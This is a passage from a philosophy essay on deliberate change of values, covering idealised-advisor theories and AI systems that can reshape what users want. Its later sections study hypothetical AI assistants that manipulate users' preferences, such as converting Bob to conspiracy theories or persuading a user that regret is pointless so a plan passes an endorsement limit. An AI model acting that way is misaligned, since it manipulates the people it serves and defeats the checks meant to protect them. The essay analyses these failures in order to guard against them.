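Thinking faster matters because people overlook things. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler method after another week's thought, and prefer it. The clause about being the people we wish we were covers conflicts like the unwilling addict's. In another example, Fred has decided to kill Steve out of hatred, which he rationalises as protecting others. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, his plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The last clause is there because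 people form their values by living and arguing with one another. A prediction of how Fred would develop alone in a padded cell would leave out the effect of other people on his values.

The word "coherent" refers to agreement between people. The machine would act on wishes that many people's volitions share, but it wouldn't simply follow the majority. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent.

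### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky uses three terms for what can go wrong with such a prediction:

- **Spread** is how unpredictable a person's volition is. If there is a 30 per cent chance that she will want a banana tomorrow, her volition has some spread.
- **Muddle** is how far it contradicts itself. Someone is muddled if she wouldn't want the banana once she had it but would complain if she didn't get it. Bykvist's example about marriage has the same structure.
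- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree. At a medium distance she would need a lot of education and argument before it became obvious. At a long distance she wouldn't even find it outrageous, because she couldn't understand it.

If an hour's honest thought would make Marta drop her plan, the verdict against it is only a short distance from what she thinks now. Yudkowsky thinks people should not extrapolate their friends' views any further than this, because they predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering for someone's own good. On this view, if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, people should accept that friend's answer.

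Yudkowsky would let the machine look further ahead, but mainly for warnings, because distance and spread weaken a "yes" from our future selves much faster than a "no". Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves would care enormously about cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky doesn't think this is a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but he thinks it probably is a reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes.

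He was revising these ideas as he wrote, and later in the same essay he worried that his rules about how much agreement the machine needs would make its starting procedure too hard to replace. He meant the procedure only as a starting point, which people's volitions could use to choose something better. He wanted to look ahead partly because slavery once seemed normal and harmless to many people, and some practice that seems harmless today may be as bad.

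### Railton's adviser and Lewis's definition

Philosophers had already used similar ideas to explain what is good for a person. In a 1986 article, Peter Railton described Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and longs for milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated, and that milk would make him worse while clear fluids would help. Railton then imagined Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who has full and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are in Lonnie's interest.

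Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, not what Lonnie-Plus would want for himself, because the two can differ. Lonnie-Plus knows everything in a medical handbook, so he has no use for one, but he might well want Lonnie to have one.

Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, proposes that, roughly, something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. On this account, to value something is to desire to desire it, as an unwilling addict desires to desire abstinence. Conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing, so that we can vividly picture what it would be like. According to Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, Lewis called his position "subjectivism with bells and whistles".

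Lewis also asks who "we" are, and the answer matters a great deal for judging deliberate changes. Suppose a society altered its members so that, even with the fullest acquaintance, they would desire to desire cruelty. If "we" means people as they are now, cruelty would still be worthless, and the altered people would be unable to see that. But the alteration would have made cruelty valuable if "we" means whoever is alive at the time. A society could then never become unable to recognize what is valuable by changing its dispositions, because what is valuable would change with them.

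Lewis says that his theory "comes too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed. If "we" means people as they are now, present people have a fixed standard for judging the change. But the altered people would use "we" to mean themselves, and they could call kindness worthless by the same kind of definition. The socialist heir and his reactionary counterpart were in the same position.

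Even people alive today may differ in what they are disposed to value. If they do, Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes two unwelcome results. Nothing might be a value, because nothing draws the same response from everyone. Or there might be no value as such, only value for particular people or groups.

Lewis denies that something could be a value if we are not disposed to value it, and asks anyone who disagrees for a detailed story of how that could happen. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, a lecture handout, describes someone who cares about keeping her surroundings extremely clean but doubts that this has great value. She also thinks theology could supply the detail Lewis wants. A believer might say, for example, that God has given some things a worth no human would ever come to appreciate. Svavarsdóttir concludes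 that Lewis hasn't captured the ordinary concept of value, though one could still defend his definition as a proposal to replace it. Philosophers who think value is independent of everyone's attitudes would resist the replacement too.

### What idealisation does to the claim

Idealised values can condemn a change that a person's actual values favour. Marta's plan was worth 2.5 to her when she valued success at 10. Suppose that after an honest hour she would see that the chairman's flattery had inflated that figure, and would value success at only 4, with her other figures unchanged. Write U* for the utilities she would have after reflecting. Then

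EU*(change) = 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−15) = −1.7.

Staying as she is still counts as 0. If she goes ahead without the hour's thought, her choice follows her current values but is bad by U*, the idealised version of them. So the original argument fails if "bad by her values" means bad by U*.

Idealisation can also count against keeping one's current values. It would do so for the man raised in the code of honour if his other values led him to reject the code on reflection.

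The test idealises the values a person had before the change, which matters because a thorough enough change would always pass if we idealised only the later ones. Someone who deliberately took a drug like the dealer's, for example, might approve of the result however long he reflected. Idealising his earlier values lets us say that he made a mistake and also destroyed his means of discovering it.

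Asking what people would value if they knew more improves on the current-values standard, because it lets people criticise a deliberate change without appealing to values that the person whose values change doesn't share in any form. But it works only if there is a fact about what she would value on reflection, and if she has reason to care about that fact.

### Whether one adviser could know enough

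To compare medicine with the garden, Nadia's informed adviser has to know what each life is like from the inside. The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that one person may be unable to hold all of this knowledge at once. Some lives are shaped partly by what the people living them don't know. Someone who has lived through a hundred careers can't also have the outlook of a woman who has worked only in one village bakery and has never wondered about doing anything else.

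If she tried the lives one after another, her time in the hospital would affect how she experienced the bakery. If she forgot each life before starting the next, she could experience each without that influence, but she would need the memories back to compare them, and a much-changed person may not be able to judge from a memory of contentment how good it was. Sobel also worried that the adviser might view any ordinary life as we might view living with severe brain damage ourselves. She might then think that Nadia would be better off dead, which wouldn't help Nadia choose between a garden and a hospital.

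In a related argument, Connie Rosati claimed in 1995 that how a person takes in an experience depends on her character. A timid person and a bold one would learn different things from a month on a ward. To appreciate every possible life fully, the adviser would need to have had many different characters. It is then unclear why she would still be Nadia, or why Nadia should trust her advice.

*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* illustrates how far knowledge can take people from their present concerns. It contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a large random pattern in Conway's Game of Life would eventually die out. The game is a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. If the hunter learned enough, he might come to care about the grid, but it would be odd to tell him that he already really cares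 about it. He would have gained a new interest, as Jane does when she learns to love music.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes this further in a 2021 essay. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrors that reflect light in extremely complicated patterns. The actual Carlsmith would prefer a world of happy puppies. The imagined version tells him this would be a ridiculous mistake, but can't explain why in terms he could follow. Carlsmith can't tell whether the imagined version has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong.

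One reply is to ask less of the adviser. Lonnie-Plus doesn't need to have lived every possible life to see that Lonnie should drink water. Nadia could learn a lot from a version of herself who had worked for a month at the clinic and a month in the garden. This is sensible, and it fits Yudkowsky's advice to stay within a short distance when helping a friend. But an adviser who knows only a little more than Nadia may overlook the same things she does. An adviser who had thought for only a month longer than a typical slaveholder might well have approved of slavery.

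Nadia might know what the adviser would say and still be unmoved. Svavarsdóttir discusses this objection to dispositional theories and suggests that someone's reaction depends on why they ask what is valuable. If Nadia only wants the correct answer, she should welcome an oracle who spares her the thinking. If she wants to do the thinking and feeling herself, the oracle is as unwelcome as someone who names the murderer at the start of a thriller. This explains why an ideal self's verdict can seem irrelevant, but it also means that predicting what Nadia would conclude on reflection is a poor substitute for letting her reflect.

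### When the order of reflection changes the verdict

Even a modest adviser may not give a single answer. Suppose idealising Marta's values means letting her have two experiences before she judges her plan. In one, she sits with her elderly neighbour through the neighbour's last illness. In the other, she uncovers a fraud at a children's hospital and saves a ward from closing. She can do this only because other accountants respect her enough to listen.

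The experience she has first affects how she understands the second. If she sits with her neighbour first, she learns how much company can mean to someone. When she later saves the ward, she is pleased but notices how much she is enjoying her colleagues' praise, and distrusts it. If she saves the ward first, she learns how much good a respected accountant can do. When she later sits with her neighbour, she is moved but mostly thinks about how much better a well-run nursing service would be than visits from an accountant.

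Suppose a positive score means that she favours her plan, and she starts at 0. Her first experience changes her score by 3 points and her second by 1.

| Order | After the first | After both | Verdict on the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness, then hospital | +3 | 3 − 1 = +2 | Approves |
| Hospital, then illness | −3 | −3 + 1 = −2 | Rejects |

Both Martas have had the same experiences and know the same facts. Each can explain why the other is wrong, since one thinks her counterpart is vain and the other thinks hers is sentimental. More time won't necessarily make them agree if each is satisfied with her view. The average of their scores is 0, the same as Marta's starting score.

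Someone could tell each of them that she would have reached the opposite view if the order had been different. A fully informed person would know this, and it ought to make both of them less confident. But if each lost half her confidence, they would still disagree, at +1 and −1. They would agree only if both gave up their conclusions entirely, and then Marta's idealised values would not count for or against her plan.

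Carlsmith suspects that real people's values depend on order in this way, and that full information alone wouldn't prevent this. He gives the example of an altruist who learns that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists. The novel contains no falsehoods or bad arguments. The altruist's idealised values are egoistic if full information includes having read the novel, but not if the novel counts as a kind of brainwashing. He can't decide which by checking whether the novel leads readers to the truth about values, because on this view the truth about his values is whatever the right procedure produces.

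Yudkowsky expected some of this and treated it as what he called "spread". Where humanity's development is unpredictable, he wanted the machine to leave options open and wait for people to decide for themselves. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he later described the task as superposing the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species, meaning the various settled views people might reach, instead of choosing one in advance.

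His greater caution about "yes" than about "no" is useful for Marta. One of her two reflective selves objects, so she shouldn't do anything she can't undo. She can join the residents' association and visit her neighbour on Sundays, but she shouldn't resign from her firm. The same caution is less attractive for the man raised in the code of honour, because giving objections more weight makes it easier for him to stay as he is. He could probably find some order of reflection in which he would object to becoming gentle.

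### Who chooses the procedure

Someone has to decide which conditions are better for judging. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that the usual requirements, such as full information, calm reflection and plenty of time, are themselves preferences about preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are excited or in love. A procedure that requires calm discounts those preferences in favour of ones these people might not recognise as their own.

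Carlsmith considers three ways to justify choosing one procedure over another. The first is to find a procedure that is best regardless of what anybody wants. Full information is the most promising candidate, because a person who has it isn't missing any facts. But having all the facts doesn't settle a conflict between two things she values for their own sake, just as Marta's two experiences didn't settle hers.

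The second is to use the procedure the person now favours. This keeps the standard her own, but she may be torn between procedures, just as she is torn between values. It also leaves no basis for criticising the procedure she favours. Someone might, for example, favour a procedure that fixes his beliefs early and never exposes him to contrary evidence. Objecting that he wouldn't choose it if he thought about it more already assumes another procedure.

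The third is to use the procedure Marta would favour once idealised. This is circular, and as a test it is too easy to pass. Anyone who could brainwash her into living for paperclips could also make her believe that the brainwashing was how she came to see clearly. Hume thought the moral sense would approve of itself, and so pass a similar test.

Rosati later proposed combining two levels, so that the ideal conditions are ones the person would care about under ordinary good conditions, when she is awake, calm and not overlooking anything she already knows. This isn't fully circular, because it starts with the person more or less as she is. But it still gives her present values a good deal of influence, since they determine which reflection counts. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak preference about preferences shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. If Nadia mildly wishes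 to be a reflective person and passionately loves her garden, it isn't obvious that the wish should override the love.

Yudkowsky accepted that people have to start somewhere. He thought that a good enough first procedure could produce a better one to replace it. But he also wrote that different acceptable starting points might lead to different final procedures, each consistent by its own standards. The programmers would then have influenced the result, however fair they had tried to be. People could use each procedure to judge the next small improvement, and a person might well trust the first few. But this is stepwise endorsement again, and as in the example of Gandhi's hundred pills, a long series of approved steps can lead to values the person would have rejected at the start.

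A more hopeful reply is that the different procedures may mostly agree. Carlsmith allows that they might, and that even partial agreement may be enough to be useful. He doubts that any plausible version of himself would want to spend its life eating bricks or torturing cats. If nearly every reasonable way of reflecting condemns a change, the person has good reason to avoid it, even though no single procedure is the correct one. By this looser test, Fred's plan to kill Steve is clearly a mistake. The test doesn't settle whether Marta's plan is one, so she will have to decide without an ideal self to copy. Carlsmith thinks Marta's situation is the normal one, and that people partly create their values by choosing which of their possible selves to listen to.

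Some people would trust reflection anyway, as a kind of bet. They reason that if all good procedures lead to the same values, they gain by following one, and if the procedures lead to different values, no result is better than another, so they lose nothing. This is reasonable for someone who is unsure what she values, but someone with firm convictions can lose a lot. A woman who has spent her life opposing cruelty to animals might follow a procedure that leads her to stop caring about it, when an equally good one would have left her values unchanged. By her present values, that would be a serious loss, and she would have no proof that those values were mistaken.

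## A computer system that can change what its users want

People who use recommendation systems and chatbots may come to value different things without choosing any change, unlike a woman who chooses a procedure for reflection and lets it change her mind about cruelty to animals. The argument about deliberate change doesn't apply to these users, because it assumes that the person who undergoes the change also chose it. The change can still be good or bad by their values, and engineers who want a system to serve its users have to decide which of those values to go by.

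Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems. She tells her AI assistant to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. So far, the assistant is in much the same position as the Russian nobleman's wife. But suppose its developers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health raised her satisfaction more than encouraging her to eat well. The assistant will then have helped make her want the fast food. She really is satisfied, although her earlier self might be horrified.

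### A model in which the ratings can change

Engineers often describe a system's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function. The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives a number for taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the one with the highest expected total reward. The reward function stays fixed, so using it to represent what a user wants means assuming that her wants never change.

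Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the user's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how she rates the system's actions. An action can now change the user as well as the world:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) = the probability that action a leads from s and θ to s′ and θ′.

Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. Since θ includes beliefs and moods, the model covers more than changes in what someone values for its own sake. Two versions of the same user can now rate the same action differently, so engineers have to choose whose ratings to add up. Over H rounds, they could use:

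- **the ratings of each moment:** the sum of R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), where θt is her state in round t;
- **her first ratings:** the same sum with θ0 in every round;
- **her last ratings:** the same sum with θH in every round.

The choice makes no difference if one policy is best by every set of ratings she could come to have. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no such policy exists.

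They say that a system influences the user if θ develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. A standard creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best by that standard influences the user. Neither definition requires anyone to intend the change. A company may want only longer viewing times, but that standard still creates an incentive for influence if all the best policies for keeping people watching also change what they value.

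### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In one of the paper's examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary state. Ordinary Bob rates a round of doing nothing at 10 and a round of conspiracy theories at −100, even for rounds in which he would have come to enjoy them. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates doing nothing at −100 and conspiracy theories at 100. Over ten rounds, the ratings add up as follows:

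| Ratings used | System never shows them | System always shows them |
|---|---|---|
| Each moment's, starting from ordinary Bob | 100 | 800 |
| Bob's last | 100 | 1,000 |
| Bob's first, if he starts out ordinary | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob's first, if he starts out a conspiracy theorist | −1,000 | 1,000 |

The system should convert Bob if each round is scored by the ratings he holds at the time. He rates the first round at −100 and each of the other nine at 100. Over n rounds, converting him scores 100n − 200 and leaving him alone scores 10n, so converting him scores higher if there are at least three rounds. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for a class of cases where the user has two possible sets of ratings and the change can't be reversed. The system has an incentive to change the user if it plans far enough ahead and her average rating after the change would be higher than any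 average she could have without it.

If we judge the system by Bob's last ratings, it does best by converting him, even if there is only one round, because by the end he no longer objects. If we judge it by his first ratings, it does best by not converting him if he starts out ordinary. But if he starts out a conspiracy theorist, it does best by keeping him one, and by converting him again if he ever recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every so often might not help, because the system has kept him in a state where he gives the same answer.

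A defender of the moment-by-moment standard might say that if conversion were so bad, ordinary Bob would rate it low enough to outweigh all his later enjoyment. Carroll and colleagues reply that the other Bob could then raise his own ratings, and the two could keep adjusting their ratings forever. Adding up the ratings also raises Pettigrew's problem of how to put two selves' ratings on one scale.

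### Eight standards and two more users

The paper compares eight standards in all. The fourth uses the ratings the person would have had at each moment if the system had done nothing. The fifth uses the ratings the person has at each moment, but allows only policies that don't alter how those ratings develop. The sixth considers only the next round. The seventh uses one set of ratings that someone has chosen as correct, such as a person's idealised values.

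The eighth is the paper's own proposal. A policy passes only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of ratings the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that no other policy improves on by some sets of ratings while being at least as good by the rest.

Two more of the paper's examples show how these standards differ. Derek wants above all to write poetry, even if it won't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to write, but he would then hate the life. This example is adapted from Parfit's discussion of his own early wish to be a poet. In the other example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. She doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised, she wants it to nudge her even when she is tired.

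| Ratings used | Ordinary Bob | Derek | Tired Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each moment's | Convert | Leave alone | Nudge |
| Last | Convert | Push into poetry | Nudge |
| First | Leave alone | Push into poetry | Leave alone |
| Those he or she would have had anyway | Leave alone | Push into poetry | Leave alone |
| Each moment's, with no influence allowed | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |
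| The next round's only | Leave alone | Push into poetry | Leave alone |
| Every set, compared with doing nothing | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |

The table omits the seventh standard because its advice depends on which ratings somebody picks. Derek's case shows that the chosen ratings may not last. If the system serves only his ambition, it will make him someone who no longer has that ambition, and then keep encouraging him even though he rates every round at −10.

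Under two of the standards, the system leaves all three people alone, but each standard has a drawback. One never allows influence, so the system can't help anyone improve their values. The other, the paper's own, permits influence in principle, but one unfavorable set of ratings is enough to block it. Tired Diana's objection rules out the nudges, just as ordinary Bob's rules out the conspiracy theories.

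Diana's case is mathematically identical to Bob's, with the same ratings of 10, −100 and 100. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone. No rule based only on the numbers can produce both outcomes. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might distinguish the two cases, but they doubt that engineers could collect everything relevant from real users.

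They conclude that all eight standards either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. The examples are tiny and show only that such failures can happen, not how often. The authors also acknowledge that they used their own judgement to decide which outcomes count as failures. They are confident that Bob's conversion is bad but consider nudging Diana hard to assess.

A doubtful change can meet even the strictest standard. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI system can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. He has then gone from −1 to 0 by his original ratings, but he is at −5 by his new ones because he is anxious and still missing his target. The change meets the standard because every version of Charlie prefers two units to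 one. The anxiety comes with the new outlook, and no version of him gets to say whether he wants that outlook. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that people in their model can rate what the system does but can't directly rate a move from one set of ratings to another. The model therefore leaves out higher-order desires like the unwilling addict's.

### Judging the process

The way each change comes about might separate Bob from Diana, even if the numbers can't. In *1. Premise one* (2023), the first of a series of online essays, Nora Ammann argued that human values are malleable. In the next essay, Ammann proposed that the process behind a change of values makes it legitimate or illegitimate, whatever values result.

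The essay compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for weeks and goes to concerts, much like Callard's music student. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommendation system starts showing Finley videos about it, and within weeks Finley is obsessed.

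Ammann asks how far each person directed the change, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have given up at any point. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings with the cult, but its methods then undermined her control. Finley's case falls in between. A company showed Finley the videos without being asked, for its own commercial reasons, and such platforms can encourage compulsive viewing, but nobody coerced Finley.

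This test has an advantage over asking for approval, because Elsa's change fails it no matter how much she now loves jazz. It also explains what is wrong with Bob's conversion without relying on his ratings from before or after it.

Readers who commented on the essay raised several difficulties. One pointed out that people absorb the values of almost any group they join, at first pretending to hold them and later holding them sincerely. The commenter thought this was fine, yet hardly anyone plans or steers such a change. The same commenter brought up Gandhi's pills. If Gandhi knowingly takes one and signs an agreement that restricts what he can do later, he has directed the change himself, but his later self can't correct its course. The change then passes one part of the test and fails the other.

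Another commenter compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping halfway is dangerous. A person might have good reason to go through with such a change, and her idealised self might agree. Ammann saw the appeal of this but doubted that people have a single idealised self, or could know what it would accept. Ammann also admitted that the test rules out some good changes. It would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful, unless the process somehow respected each person's control. This is a serious drawback, but it follows from a deliberate choice to risk missing some improvements in order to prevent manipulation.

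A later essay in the series considers systems that obstruct legitimate change. For example, George asks an AI assistant to suggest a new hobby, and it picks one that fits the values he already has. He may never come across anything that would have taught him to value something new. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea that explicit measures narrow people's attention. Students who aim for a high grade average may stop noticing curiosity or wisdom, and so never learn that the measure omits them. An assistant could narrow George's attention in the same way without opposing anything he wanted, so serving someone's current values can limit their control over their future ones.

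### What a good assistant would do

Engineers might try to avoid these disputes by building systems that serve what people would want if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think this works for some changes. If someone's preferences change because she has learned new facts or found out what she enjoys, her later preferences have a better claim to be served than her earlier ones.

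But some changes in preferences don't add information. A person's preferences may drift, or she may adopt a new way of life on purpose or adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment. Her later preferences are then no better informed than her earlier ones, so the system can't decide which to serve by picking the better-informed ones. Even if Diana knows exactly how exercise will make her feel, for example, she may reject the nudges when tired and want them when energetic.

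Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are also dissatisfied with the alternatives. They say that serving current preferences gives a system reason to change them, and that averaging over a person's earlier and later selves brings back the problem of how much weight to give each self and ignores what makes them one person. They add that it isn't obvious how to draw Ammann's line between legitimate and illegitimate change. They cite the work on Bob and Diana for this last point, and Carroll is an author of both papers, so their doubt isn't independent support for that work.

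They suggest that developers should instead aim for the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume that it knows a person's values, or that she wants the same things in every setting. When she faces a hard choice, it helps her understand the options and leaves the decision to her. It doesn't manipulate her values or prevent them from changing in acceptable ways, and it may refuse to help her harm others. The authors think society should agree on the details, and that developers can train systems on people's judgements about what good assistance involves.

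This changes who sets the standard. A good teacher influences her pupils' values, and people judge her by what teachers ought to do, not only by what her pupils wanted at the start or end of the year. The ideal gives a plausible answer for Bob, since few people would call an assistant good if it turned him into a conspiracy theorist to please him. It is less helpful for Diana, because an assistant that respects her autonomy might leave her on the couch, while one that looks to the values behind her immediate wishes might nudge her off it. The proposal also relies on a distinction between acceptable and unacceptable ways of changing someone, which its authors found hard to draw. They could reply that people often recognise manipulation without a general theory of it, but that helps only when people agree.

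### Whether a system can manufacture approval

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, and try to set limits on how. In their model, a person has short-term wants, practical goals, commitments to being a certain kind of person, and abstract values. The system aims to improve her well-being, as far as it can estimate it, using only policies that satisfy certain constraints.

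One of these is reflective endorsement. If τ is the whole course of events and θT is her final preference state, the constraint is

D(τ; θT) ≤ ε.

D measures how dissatisfied she is at the end with what happened. D is high if she would prefer some readily available alternative, and ε is the highest value of D the designers will tolerate.

Bob's conversion passes this test. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates ten rounds of conspiracy theories at 1,000, and any alternative would have scored less. If the system had left him alone, he would have endorsed that outcome too. As with the government campaigns for large or small families, his approval can't show which policy was right.

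Kanwal and Tran use endorsement as a limit, so their system gains nothing by pushing dissatisfaction far below ε. But it may still gain by bringing dissatisfaction from above ε to just below it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ε is 5 and a profitable plan would leave a user with a dissatisfaction of 8. The designers could change the plan, or the system could spend the last few rounds persuading her that regret is pointless. If the persuasion lowers her dissatisfaction to 4, the original plan becomes admissible.

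Timing can have the same effect. When Carroll and colleagues score Derek's case by his last ratings, the highest-scoring policy pushes him into poetry until the final round and then stops. His old ambition returns in time for the last ratings, so he approves of the years he hated. Kanwal and Tran mention that one could instead require endorsement over a longer period. This would probably rule out the policy in Derek's case but not in Bob's, since Bob approves in every round after the first.

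Researchers measuring harmful influence face a similar problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, gives instructions for deciding whether a conversation distorted a user's values or helped to develop them. Signs of distortion include a user later saying that the chatbot talked her into a moral position, or that she resents having deferred to it. She has to connect her regret to the chatbot, and unclear cases don't count. This is a sensible way to avoid false accusations and respect people who have honestly changed their minds, but it can't detect influence so successful that the user never regrets it.

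A policy also has to meet every other constraint in *Constructive Alignment*, and not all of them depend on the user's approval. One of them, epistemic integrity, forbids the system to increase the expected error in the factual beliefs that a person's preferences depend on. This would probably protect Bob, if someone can show that the conspiracy theories are false. It wouldn't protect Elsa, because she could come to love jazz without believing anything false about it.

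The inner coherence constraint limits conflict between a person's wants, goals, commitments and values. It guards against a system that feeds her cravings at the expense of her principles. But a system could also reduce the conflict by changing her principles to match her cravings, and a more complete change would reduce it further. The last constraint, which Kanwal and Tran describe without giving a formula, requires the system to keep a person's options open when it is unclear what she wants. If the system has thoroughly changed her values, there may seem to be little doubt about what she wants, so this constraint may do little to protect her.

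Bounded influence deals most directly with manufactured approval. It compares a person's expected preferences at each moment with those she would have under a baseline policy, and limits both the gap at any moment and the sum of the gaps over time. Elsa's change could break these limits even if she was happy with it. But the constraint measures only the size of a change, so it can't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Even a small change will exceed the limit on the sum if it lasts long enough. A gap of 0.5 adds up to 5 over ten rounds and 50 over a hundred. And because the formula compares averages, a policy with an even chance of pushing someone to either of two opposite extremes might register no change at all.

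Kanwal and Tran present their proposal as a sketch and leave the measures, the limits and the baseline open. They recognise that comparing a system against no intervention is a poor test where someone's existing path involves addiction or discrimination, and that in education a human tutor may be a better comparison. The choice of baseline can decide the result. An AI trainer that gets Diana exercising every evening has a lot of influence on what she wants if the alternative is leaving her on the couch, but it may have none if the alternative is a human trainer who would have nudged her just as often.

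## A society that edits its own values

Diana's trainer works on one person, but schools, laws and broadcasters shape what millions of people value. The people who decide to change a society's values are often not the ones whose values change. Majorities decide for minorities, parents for children, and each generation decides much for the next.

The claim about deliberate change assumes that one person makes the choice. To apply it to a society, we must also assume that the values of the people who decide are the ones that count.

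A town of 100 voters might vote on whether its school should teach children to prize winning over modesty. The children, who would undergo the change, can't vote. Sixty voters mildly favour the plan and rate it 1, while forty detest it and rate it −3. The plan wins the vote, but the ratings add up to 60 − 120 = −60, so it is bad by the sum of the voters' values (assuming one person's 3 means the same as another's). It also fails if everyone has to find a change acceptable. Majority rule, adding up ratings and requiring unanimity all start from the voters' current values, but those values can't settle which method is right unless the voters happen to agree about that too.

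### People who don't have values yet

Giving the children a vote might not help. Carlsmith considers a parent who wants to influence a child only in ways the child would endorse. The parent could teach sharing and compassion, but the child might despise those virtues on reflection, as a follower of the novelist Ayn Rand would. There may be no answer to whether the child would endorse the teaching, because a small child is somewhere between a lump of clay and a fully formed agent. The parent has to rely on values the child doesn't yet have.

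Carlsmith is discussing *The Abolition of Man*, a book from the 1940s by the novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis. Lewis imagined a generation that could use eugenics and scientific education to determine the values of everyone born after it. He called the few people in charge "the conditioners" and thought their success would mean a few hundred people ruling billions. Earlier teachers had also shaped the young, but they passed on a morality that they believed bound them as well. Lewis compared them to grown birds teaching young birds to fly, and compared conditioners who recognised no such morality to poultry-keepers. He concluded that ruling without tyranny requires a belief in objective value.

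Carlsmith replies that Lewis confuses changing a person's values with affecting which people will exist. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who cares only about paperclips, and someone diverts it to a button that will create Bob, who loves joy and beauty. That person has affected who will exist without changing anyone's values. Bob is happy to exist, and he is as free as anyone else to act on what he cares about, even though someone predicted what that would be. Carlsmith doesn't think this removes every worry about tyranny.

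It does answer the charge that Bob is a slave. But it leaves no way to apply the current-values standard on Bob's behalf, because he had no values before somebody chose to create him. Alice would have approved of her own creation too. The only current values to judge by are those of the person at the boulder, who may be wrong about what is worth loving.

### A long series of popular improvements

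In February 2026, a contributor to LessWrong argued that a society able to redesign its own wants could lose everything its founders cared about. The contributor wrote that human values have a cultural part, which varies a lot, and a genetic part, which is nearly the same everywhere and pulls people back when culture strays too far. AI far more capable than people could make both parts easy to change through tailored persuasion, new drugs, devices connected to the brain and genetic engineering.

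Some of the first changes would be attractive. People might want to eliminate psychopathy, or the tendency to dehumanise outsiders. AI systems built to give people what they want would help make these changes, then serve the new wants and help with the next change. The contributor compared this arrangement to a self-driving car that steers wherever a weathervane on its front points. Fashions could also become permanent. If everyone decided for no good reason that blue cheese was important, they could edit their genes to love it and pass the taste on to their children.

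A majority might endorse each change in values on reflection, just as Gandhi approves of each pill. But the founders might still reject the final society, even after understanding it on its own terms.

In an earlier essay, the same contributor had looked for a fixed standard that such AI systems could use. One option was the values people would have had without any influence from AI, but in a society so dependent on AI, nobody could say what those were. Another was values recorded just before the technology arrived, but the people who held them would have had almost no experience of the choices their descendants faced. Averaging people's values over several decades would slow the change without stopping it. Predicting where people's own reflection would lead is like long-range weather forecasting, because small events can send a culture in very different directions.

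The contributor put the chance of losing human values in this way at roughly 50 per cent, which is one person's guess about technologies that mostly don't exist. The argument is worth taking seriously without the number, because it requires only that values become easy to change and that nothing pulls them back.

One commenter thought people would refuse to change what they value for its own sake, as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to murder, and that a wise AI would immediately protect those values. The contributor answered that people already pay for drugs that reduce their hunger, a bodily desire for food as an end in itself. That example is weak, since people take the drugs to be healthier or more attractive. A better example from the contributor is that many religious believers want to become better believers for its own sake, which is a goal about their own goals. People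 with such goals will sometimes change their intrinsic values on purpose, contrary to the commenter's prediction.

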